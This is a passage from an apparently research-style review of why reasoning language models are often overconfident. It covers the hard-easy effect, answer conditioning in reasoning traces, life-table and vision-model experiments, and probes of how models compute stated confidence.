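| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
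| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading questions from a college entrance exam | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the puzzles and underconfident by 14 points on the reading questions. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, who tend to be most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. They call it the hard–easy effect.

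The usual explanation does not involve reasoning. If a model's confidence changes less with difficulty than its accuracy does, the model will be more overconfident on harder questions. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident by 40 points on a test where it gets 40% right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where it gets 95% right. In the table, GPT-4o and o3 stated nearly the same confidence on the logic puzzles, so almost all of the difference in their calibration comes from accuracy.

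A researcher who tests models only on hard questions will find overconfidence whether or not the models write a coherent trace. Reasoning can also remove overconfidence by making a hard test easy. Michael and colleagues cannot show what a trace adds, however. On five of the six sets, every model had to write some reasoning before its answer, so those sets have no condition without reasoning.

They compared difficulty across the tests only after seeing the results, and the tests differ in many other ways. To vary difficulty alone, they built a new test called LifeEval. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current minimum age. The model predicts the age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real probability. For a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while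 the real figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the stated average was 80.5% and the real figure was 92.0%.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. But some of them may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a fairer example, because almost none of its responses contained such evidence. On the 692 responses with no sign of the tables, its ECE was still 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for the older Claude Haiku 3. On the logic puzzles, however, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 39 points.

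*Beyond Confidence* (2026) adds evidence from 12 models for the hard–easy effect. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.20 on its standard tasks and 0.42 on its hard ones. One model was slightly underconfident on the standard tasks, but none was on the hard ones.

### Whether longer traces make it worse

If confidence builds over the course of a trace, longer traces should produce more confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath found that Llama 3.1 8B was best calibrated with the longest traces. Its ECE fell from 0.104 with a limit of about 128 tokens to 0.050 with 512 and 0.015 with 2,048, whereas they had predicted that it would fall at first and then rise as traces grew.

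Even that result is doubtful. They also report that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. If both figures come from the same answers, this contradicts the reported ECE, which cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy. The whole experiment also produced only 574 valid responses from 1,368 requests.

The study that people most readily cite for the harm of long reasoning is about experts' confidence in a claim, rather than a model's confidence in its own answer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many statements with their confidence in them, from "low" to "very high". The researchers hid the labels and asked models to guess them. They did the same with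 an international agency's ratings of how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then received a growing budget of reasoning tokens, from none to 24,576. On the climate statements, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest. It overrated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, its overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

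A model that labels a claim "high confidence" when the experts wrote "medium" has overrated the evidence for the claim. It may still be quite unsure whether its label is correct, but Lacombe and colleagues did not ask models how sure they were. Their result is therefore a warning about how models present science to the public, but only indirect evidence that reasoning inflates models' confidence in their own answers. They also tested reasoning budgets on only one model.

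They also let Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, which raised accuracy to 88.3% and 89.3%. They conclude that access to evidence matters more than extra reasoning. That is plausible, but the IPCC prints its labels right after the statements, so the models may simply have found the answers.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between the length of the reasoning and the final confidence on another type of task, problems with several solutions. On these problems, a model can easily stop too soon and believe that it has found every solution. As the problems became more complex, models that reasoned at length became less confident, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even though they missed more solutions. Spending more time on reflection also reduced overconfidence.

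The two results may differ because of what the extra text contains. On a problem with several solutions, further search can turn up an answer the model had missed, which is a reason for doubt. A model judging a climate statement without new evidence can do little except elaborate on its first impression. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that forcing reasoning models to continue reasoning did not necessarily improve calibration, and they attributed the benefit of reasoning to its quality rather than its quantity.

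### Whether confidence separates good traces from bad ones

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) attribute overconfidence to coherence more directly. They tested whether nine reasoning models keep a correct answer when a user objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that most people disagree. In earlier work, adding confidence scores to the conversation had helped ordinary models keep their answers. It did not help the reasoning models, so Li and colleagues examined the scores to find out why.

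The confidence scores clustered around 93% to 95% and hardly depended on whether the answer was right. Their correlation with correctness was 0.07, not statistically significant, and the AUROC was 0.57, only a little better than guessing. Li and colleagues write that a model "talks itself into" high confidence, and that the fluency and coherence of its trace may be the cause. They did not test this explanation, because they neither rated the traces for coherence nor compared the scores with scores for answers without a trace.

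It is not clear that these models were overconfident. They answered between 82% and 95% of the questions correctly before any objection, so an average confidence of 93.5% is not obviously too high. The formula for the confidence score also pushes it upwards. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, four of which make up the phrase "The correct answer:", which the prompt requires. If the model is certain of that phrase and gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.70^(1/5), or 0.93. A letter with a probability of 0.30 would still score 0.79.

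This objection doesn't necessarily explain the low AUROC, because a formula can bring the scores closer together without changing their order. But Li and colleagues do not say which of the nine models the figures come from, and Claude, one of the nine, doesn't return token probabilities. The finding suggests that answer probabilities after long traces can be poor at identifying errors, but the cause is still unknown.

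The benchmark in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses coherence more directly by examining whether a model's most confident traces are also well reasoned. The researchers sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks. They ranked each model's traces by the average probability of the least likely tenth of their tokens. This measures confidence in the wording of the whole trace, which can be high even when the final answer is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini then rated samples of the traces from 1 to 5 on coherence, internal consistency, usefulness of the steps and factual accuracy. The reasoning score is the average of these four ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100.

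If coherence drove confidence, the most confident traces should tend to be better reasoned in every model. When the researchers narrowed the selection from the most confident half of the traces to the most confident tenth, the reasoning score rose in six models and fell in three. It rose from 72.2 to 79.9 in the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and fell from 81.5 to 69.7 in Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning.

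Repetition explains much of that drop. In one problem, Frank takes three days to read a 249-page book, and Phi-4-Reasoning correctly works out that he reads 83 pages a day. It then repeats its final answer for about 8,600 characters. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the trace ranked in the 96th percentile for confidence even though its coherence was rated 1 out of 5.

The benchmark is a limited test of premise 3. Pathak and colleagues report the four ratings only as an average, so the link between coherence and confidence could be stronger or weaker than the average suggests. The judge was also given the correct answer, which may have affected its ratings of the reasoning.

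The coherence rating is also not quite the same as narrative coherence, because it can penalize a model for correcting itself. In one trace, a model gives the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132 as 4, then goes back, factorizes both numbers and gets the correct answer, 12. The trace is messy and repetitive, and the judge gave it 2 out of 5 for coherence, even though the correction is the most valuable part of it.

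### Current models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Their successors generate text in the same way, so a trace that has settled on an answer will probably still make that answer look more certain. This may harm calibration less in stronger models. In Fu and colleagues' results, the harm was smallest in GPT-4o, the most capable of the seven models, and a stronger model would make fewer errors on the same questions, so it would have fewer to be overconfident about. But the hard–easy effect suggests that the overconfidence would return on questions that are hard for the new model.

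In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for estimates that a decision-maker might want from an expert, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each of 400 questions, a model gave its best estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

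Better models gave better ranges, but they were still far too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. Setting the models to reason more widened the ranges relative to the estimates, so in that sense the models became less confident, but it did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value. A wider range can still miss if its centre is far off. On one set of health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%.

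The comparison between levels of reasoning is rough because models sometimes failed to answer. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions, often because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and the questions it did answer tended to be easier. The lowest setting also still allowed some reasoning, so Hobor and colleagues could not measure how confident the same models would have been without any. They do show that recent models can be severely overconfident after reasoning, and that more reasoning does not reliably fix this.

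Anthropic has since released stronger models and published related findings in the system cards, or reports, that accompany them. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. This is a change in willingness to answer, which is separate from calibration. A model that starts answering questions on which it is 60% confident will make more mistakes, but it is not overconfident if it gets 60% of those questions right. Outsiders cannot repeat Fu and colleagues' experiment on most leading models because they cannot see token probabilities or cannot switch off hidden reasoning.

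## Why a settled trace makes its answer look certain

By the time a model gives its final answer, the trace usually contains that answer or leaves only one possibility. A model that has just written "so the Earth must be closest in July" will almost certainly answer "July", so its answer probability will be close to 1 whether or not July is right. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning.

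### One run and the average of many runs

Given only the question, a model could generate many different traces, which may lead to different answers. Each token it samples makes some of those traces more likely and others less likely. Once the trace contains a conclusion, nearly every continuation ends in the same answer. Researchers measure the answer's probability at that point.

The model's overall tendency to give an answer is an average over all the traces it could write. If x is the question, r a trace and y an answer, then

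p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r), summed over all traces r.

Here p(r | x) is the chance that the model writes trace r, and p(y | x, r) is the answer probability after that trace. Suppose half of the traces end in answer A and half in answer B, and each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Then

p(A | x) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50.

Each run gives its answer a probability of 99%, but the runs are split evenly between two answers. Only one of them can be right, so at most half of the runs are right, and the model is overconfident by at least 0.49 on this question. On any question with one right answer, a model cannot be right more often than it gives its most common answer. If that answer appears in 70% of runs and the mean answer probability is 0.95, the model is overconfident by at least 0.25.

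There are too many possible traces to add up, so *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) approximates the sum by sampling several traces separately and averaging each answer's support across them. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that the sum over traces can differ from the probability the model gives an answer when it writes no trace. A model might favour A when it answers directly but be evenly split when it reasons.

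The probability of the final answer would rise during a trace even in a model that reasoned perfectly, since working out a sum ought to make its result more certain. In the example, the probability of A climbs from 0.50 to 0.99 in half of the runs and falls to 0.01 in the other half, so it stays at 0.50 on average. But researchers usually track the answer that each run ends with, and that answer's probability rises in every run. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction for stated confidence. Before reasoning, the figure should be the chance that the model will solve the problem, and afterwards the chance that this particular answer is right. The rise becomes a problem when wrong answers gain as much as right ones.

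### Hiding the answer in the trace

Welch and colleagues looked for this problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested four open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters (Gemma 3, InternVL3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL), each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They also tested a version of the smaller Qwen model that its developers had trained to reason. In one example, the model gives a length as 3 inches, both with and without a trace, when the right answer is 2. Its confidence in "3" is higher after the trace.

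Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how well low confidence identifies wrong answers. It is calculated by discarding a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracking the error rate of those that remain. If confidence is useful, the error rate falls faster than it would if the answers were discarded at random. The PRR is this improvement over random discarding divided by the improvement from discarding every wrong answer first. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Like AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

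These are the results for the answer probability of the smaller Qwen model:

| Questions | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: with trace | Accuracy: reasoning-trained | PRR: direct | PRR: with trace | PRR: reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Photos that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
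| Expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) | 38.1% | 46.0% | 56.6% | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On visual mathematics, the reasoning-trained model answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, but its answer probability was almost useless for identifying its wrong answers. Instructing models to reason lowered the PRR in all 16 combinations of model and question set, and worsened the ECE of the answer probability in 13 of them. For InternVL3 on MathVista, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200 while accuracy hardly changed, so inflated confidence is the likely cause.

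Welch and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by whether the answer became right, stayed right, became wrong or stayed wrong when the model reasoned. The answer probability tended to rise in all four. They also cut traces from MathVista at successive points and measured the probability of the model's final answer. It rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Agreement between runs and the probability of "yes" showed no such general rise.

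The ranking can get worse when scores rise by different amounts for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, a right answer might go from 0.80 to 0.98 and a wrong one from 0.55 to 0.99 because the wrong answer appears more often in its trace. An equal average rise does not explain why the ranking got worse, because adding the same amount to every score would leave their order unchanged.

The traces fit this explanation. Answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Longer traces went with lower confidence, after controlling for whether the answer was right, so the amount of text alone was not raising confidence. But a model may also repeat an answer because it strongly preferred it from the start, and then the repetition would be a result of its confidence rather than the cause.

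Welch and colleagues therefore changed the traces directly. They took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which the smaller Qwen model had named its final answer in the trace, masked every exact mention of it, and measured that answer's probability again. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens instead.

| Text before the answer | PRR on OK-VQA | PRR on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
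| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored about 94% of the ranking quality lost because of the trace, while random masking restored about 19%. The final answers were the same with and without masking, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the difference.

This is evidence that the settled conclusion, rather than the argument's coherence, distorts the model's confidence. Masking the answer removes only a word or two and leaves most of the argument in place, so it should have helped little if coherence were the problem. It does leave a gap in the argument, but random gaps helped far less. However, the OK-VQA traces averaged only 49 tokens, which leaves little room for a coherent argument, and Welch and colleagues did not rate any traces for coherence. They also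 report how masking changed the ranking but not how far it lowered average confidence, so the test is only indirect evidence about overconfidence.

On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Welch and colleagues suggest that masks there can disrupt the structured reasoning a solution needs, as the drop after random masking indicates. Masking may also recover little because a calculation can settle an answer without stating it. A trace that reads "6 × 7 =" followed by a mask still points to 42. The coherence of the reasoning could also explain part of the remaining loss, and this experiment cannot separate its effect from that of an implied answer.

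In a final test on 200 MathVista questions, the same model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with its earlier traces and answers still in view. After one round, the answer probability rose to nearly 1. The model could copy its previous answer, so this is the clearest case of a high probability that is no evidence of correctness.

### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath put their account of overconfidence into mathematical form. Their "hypothesis lock-in" model makes these assumptions:

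1. The model draws a starting hypothesis, h₀, from the question.
2. It writes each token of the trace in the light of h₀ and the tokens so far. The chance that the next token supports h₀ never falls.
3. Its confidence depends on consistency, the share of tokens so far that support h₀. Higher consistency never means lower confidence.
4. The answer is right only if h₀ was right.

From these they derive the proposition that average confidence never falls as the trace gets longer, while accuracy stays the same.

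The proof has a gap, because rising average consistency does not guarantee rising average confidence. Suppose each token has an even chance of supporting h₀, and the model is confident only if more than 80% of the tokens do. It is confident half the time after one token but only a quarter of the time after two, since both tokens must then support h₀. This example satisfies all four assumptions, yet average confidence falls. The proposition does hold if confidence rises linearly with consistency. Even then, most of the result comes from the fourth assumption, which rules out the possibility that reasoning corrects a mistake.

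Their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gives the lock-in model little support. For each amount of reasoning, they report the accuracy and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and adding the two gives the mean confidence:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Gap | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% |
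| Solve step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% |

Confidence was already so high without reasoning that it had little room to rise. Accuracy is held fixed in the model, but in the table it rose by 28 points from the first row to the last, and the gap between confidence and accuracy halved.

Ten of the eleven confident errors they list as examples come from direct answers, so there was no trace to lock the model in. The eleventh is on a logic question. Told that all A are B and all B are C, the model agrees with full confidence that all C are A. They cite this error as a sign of lock-in because the model still made it after brief reasoning, but it had made the same mistake without reasoning.

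Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule for stopping a trace before it makes the model overconfident. The rule samples several continuations from the current point and ends the reasoning if confidence exceeds their agreement by some margin, such as 0.10. But if the lock-in model is right, the continuations all share the same h₀ and will tend to agree, so the rule would often fail when it is most needed. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the rule fails when the samples share an error, and they have not tested it.

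The likely answer can change partway through a real trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked such changes in 16 open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions by stopping each trace at several points, sampling continuations, and counting the answers. In one trace, most continuations from earlier points led to 12 and most from later points led to 18, which could not happen if the model never dropped its starting hypothesis.

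They also measured how early a trace commits to an answer, meaning the point after which at least 80% of continuations keep reaching the same answer. Where models were most accurate, they committed 0.53 standard deviations earlier than the task average and changed their leading answer less often. Early commitment is therefore not in itself a sign of error, but this result does not show that it improves accuracy, because strong models may simply find the questions easy.

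### Signs of correctness in how a trace settles

Several studies have predicted errors from the way a trace reaches its answer, with moderate success, so commitment is at least somewhat related to correctness.

The simplest signal is trace length. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), Devic, Peale and colleagues found that shorter traces more often led to correct answers, but only in models with reasoning training. For OpenThinker2-32B, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.728 over ten question sets, ranging from 0.616 to 0.810. Length was about as informative as stated confidence, and adding the two scores usually worked better than using either alone.

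Trace length helped to predict errors even among mathematics problems that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult, which suggests that long traces and errors don't occur together only because hard questions produce both. Length was less informative on the hardest problems. Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the text could easily have gone another way. Counting a single such word, often "maybe", predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.724, though they picked the best word for each question set after seeing the results. All of their models derive from Qwen2.5.

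Other researchers use the model's confidence in every token of the trace. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that confidence differs only slightly at each step between right and wrong answers to mathematics questions, but that the differences add up over the whole trace. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network to predict correctness from the confidence values for each token, without the question or the text. The network separated right from wrong traces on three benchmarks, and the values near the end of the trace were the most informative.

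Liu and colleagues sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and weighted each trace's vote by the network's score. This improved accuracy only slightly over a simple majority vote, from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on harder mathematics, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. On ReClor, a logical reading test with tempting wrong options, the network was only modestly better than chance with this model, though it did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues note that a coherent trace can still end in the wrong option on such questions.

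Some of what looks like confidence may be length in disguise. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a popular score called DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 500 problems from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem:

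| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, school-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance. A longer trace has more chances to include a stretch of low confidence, so its lowest average tends to be lower even if nothing has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues' result may still hold, because their network can use patterns that a single minimum misses. But they did not compare their scores with length, so length could explain part of their result. Confidence also fell sharply at words that signal hesitation, such as "Wait", and recovered over about 50 tokens. Wrong traces contained slightly more of these words.

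Whether the text of a trace converges on an answer can also help indicate whether that answer is right. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) drew answers from successive points along a single trace on math competition problems and found that they varied less when the final answer was right. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, used only the text of the trace. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiple-choice questions in medicine and science but hid the options. They then converted each option and 30-word stretches of each trace into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured which option the text came closest to.

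Their score predicted whether the closest option was right with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.82. The closest option may not be the model's own answer, but the score still did better than agreement in a further test on the answers that the models gave most often. Removing the effect of length changed the AUROC by at most 0.008, so length explains little of the score's predictive power.

The score uses the next-to-last stretch of text because Boubnovski Martell and colleagues expected the last one, which often states the answer, to be misleading. This was true on the science questions, where options closer to the last stretch were less likely to be right, with fitted slopes of +22.1 for Gemini and +23.7 for Claude. In the two stretches before it, closer options were more likely to be right, with slopes between −28.8 and −48.9.

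They attribute the reversal to the last stretch pointing to the model's chosen answer, right or wrong. That can explain a weaker signal but not a reversed one, because a model that does better than chance would still point to the right option more often than to any particular wrong one. The reversal also appeared only on the science questions, so something about those final stretches is still unexplained.

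### How a trace can be informative when its final probability is not

The way a model reaches its answer in a trace can provide information that is missing from the final answer probability. Suppose a model writes 100 traces. In 60 it settles on an answer quickly, and 54 of those answers are right. In the other 40 it goes back and forth before settling, and only 16 are right. Because the model states its conclusion at the end of every trace, it then gives every answer a probability of 0.99.

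The model is right 70% of the time and overconfident by 0.29. Its answer probability is the same for every answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. Ranking the quick traces above the slow ones gives an AUROC of 0.79, so the traces still contain a difference that answer conditioning has hidden. Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence, which fits this result because a real answer probability may still reflect some of the hesitation.

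The explanation is plausible, but the studies used different models, questions and measures, and none compared all of these signals on the same traces. The AUROCs also don't measure calibration. To turn a length such as 800 tokens into a probability, someone would have to compare lengths with known outcomes.

None of these signals measures coherence, and a coherent mistake could pass all of them. The trace about July, for example, is short, contains no hesitation and moves steadily towards its answer. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared wrong answers where at least one sampled trace had proposed the right answer with wrong answers where none had. In the second group, there is less to cause hesitation because the right answer never comes up. Their convergence score gave that group higher confidence with every combination of model and question set,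 and so did agreement between the samples.

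## What a stated confidence reports

Answer conditioning can explain a high answer probability, but a model produces a stated confidence, such as "90% sure", in a separate step. That figure might reflect the evidence for the answer, the quality of the reasoning, or only the model's tendency to stick to what it has written. Recent experiments mainly support the last explanation, but none of them varied how coherent the reasoning was.

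### Rating an answer and standing by it

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence rating better predicts that its answer is right or that the model will stand by it. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no hint that a second prompt would follow. The second prompt showed the model its answer and let it either commit, which would send the answer to a (fictitious) user, or abstain, which would replace the answer with "I don't know".

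Four models did this without writing a trace: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. They answered multiple-choice questions from two sets, SimpleQA for facts and MMLU-Pro for science and mathematics. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated the AUROC for predicting the decision and subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness:

| Measure | Median gap | Gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
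| Stated confidence, in words | +0.13 | 7 of 8 combinations of model and question set |
| Stated confidence, as a number | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Answer probability | +0.018 | 2 of 8 |

The second row leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which rated more than 98% of its answers at 100. The confidence ratings stated in words contained some information about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. The answer probability predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

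A gap like this can arise even if the ratings are honest estimates of the chance that each answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 70%, and 35 of them are right. It gives another 50 answers a confidence of 50%, and 25 are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it commits to the first group and abstains on the second, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60.

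Kumaran compared two accounts of a model's stated confidence. In the first, the rating is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also reflects an inclination to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran used the answer probability as a proxy for the evidence and removed the part of the ratings it could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). The reverse analysis removed the part of the answer probability that the ratings could predict, and the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

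Kumaran takes this as evidence for the second account, because under the first the remainder should be only noise and predict nothing. But this inference holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. If the model abstains whenever the noisy rating is low, the noise also affects the decision, so the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness, which is roughly what Kumaran found. Kumaran also points out that in several combinations the remainder was *lower* for right answers, which pure noise would not produce. But in others it was higher.

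The result is still informative because the rating and the decision came from separate prompts, so a random slip in writing one number could not have affected both. Something besides the evidence in the answer probability affects both, and it raises stated confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. For a user relying on the stated confidence, that matters more than whether we call it noise or readiness to commit.

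Kumaran also looked for this shared factor inside Gemma 4. A probe that read the model's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision to abstain and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared only after the model answered.

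Kumaran tested for cause and effect in only one model, Gemma 4, using steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The pattern was the average difference between activations after answers with high and low confidence ratings, minus the part that overlapped with a similar pattern for the answer probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The pattern for the answer probability, with the overlap removed, also changed how often the model abstained, which suggests that the decision depended on that probability too.

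The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Each model was tested on four question sets, and the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. These models could see their traces both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit to it, so a coherent trace might have raised both the rating and the willingness to commit. A one-sided or repetitive trace might have had the same effect.

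### Answer probability before and after a trace

In Kumaran's main experiment, the answer probability was the better guide to correctness. Welch and colleagues found that it was almost useless after some traces. These results are compatible because the researchers measured the probability at different points. Kumaran's first four models answered without first writing a trace, so the probability reflected how strongly the question pointed to each option. After a trace, it also reflects the conclusion the model has just written.

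The reasoning models in Kumaran's study fit this explanation. Kumaran could obtain answer probabilities for seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and in four of them stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer probability did. The gap for the answer probability was again close to zero (median −0.03), but this time because the probability was almost unrelated to both correctness and the decision, each of which accounted for less than 1% of its variation in the typical combination. Only Qwen3 was tested both with and without reasoning, so differences between the models could explain some of the change.

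In the example about the Earth and the Sun, a model might give July a probability of 0.60 right after the question and 0.99 after the trace. The earlier figure would be the better warning that the answer might be wrong, but it wouldn't reflect anything a good trace would have added.

### When the model works out its rating

A model could work out its confidence as it finishes an answer and store the result, or it could wait until someone asks and then go back over the question and answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence mainly for storage. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions without a reasoning trace. They focused on the line break after the answer, which came before the request for a rating. A model cannot use later text, so any information about confidence at the line break must have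 been there before the request.

In one experiment, researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low confidence rating into a run with a high one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in that run stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings served as a control, because inserting activations from any other question might disrupt the model a little.

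In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model from using parts of the text when it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and the answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed it in about 21%. The line-break effect appeared only with a very short prompt, probably because the information can take other routes through a longer one. They therefore describe storage as the main route, but not the only one.

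The stored information includes more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first token, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a separate, richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The ratings were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

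They repeated several of the tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and found similar results, except that disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect because information about confidence was also spread across the trace. The trace could therefore influence the rating, but the experiment did not examine which properties of the trace matter.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

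Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions without a chain of thought and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how much the model's preference for high over low ratings shifted.

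They searched for the components responsible for the model's preference for high confidence ratings, using only cases where that preference was weaker for the correct answer than for the model's own wrong answer. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Removing their connections, less than 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. Largely the same components turned up on different question sets, and further tests showed that they responded to whichever answer the model had given, mostly regardless of whether it was right.

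Steering these components improved calibration on all the questions, not just those used in the search. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. The improvement was smaller on MMLU. But lowering every rating would also reduce the ECE of a model that is usually wrong. After steering, Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161. A model with 20% accuracy that rated every answer at 20% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, yet its ratings would be useless for finding errors.

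Neither model wrote a trace, so a coherent argument did not cause this overconfidence. These models seem to rate their answers highly by default, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment.

### Confidence and the words of the trace

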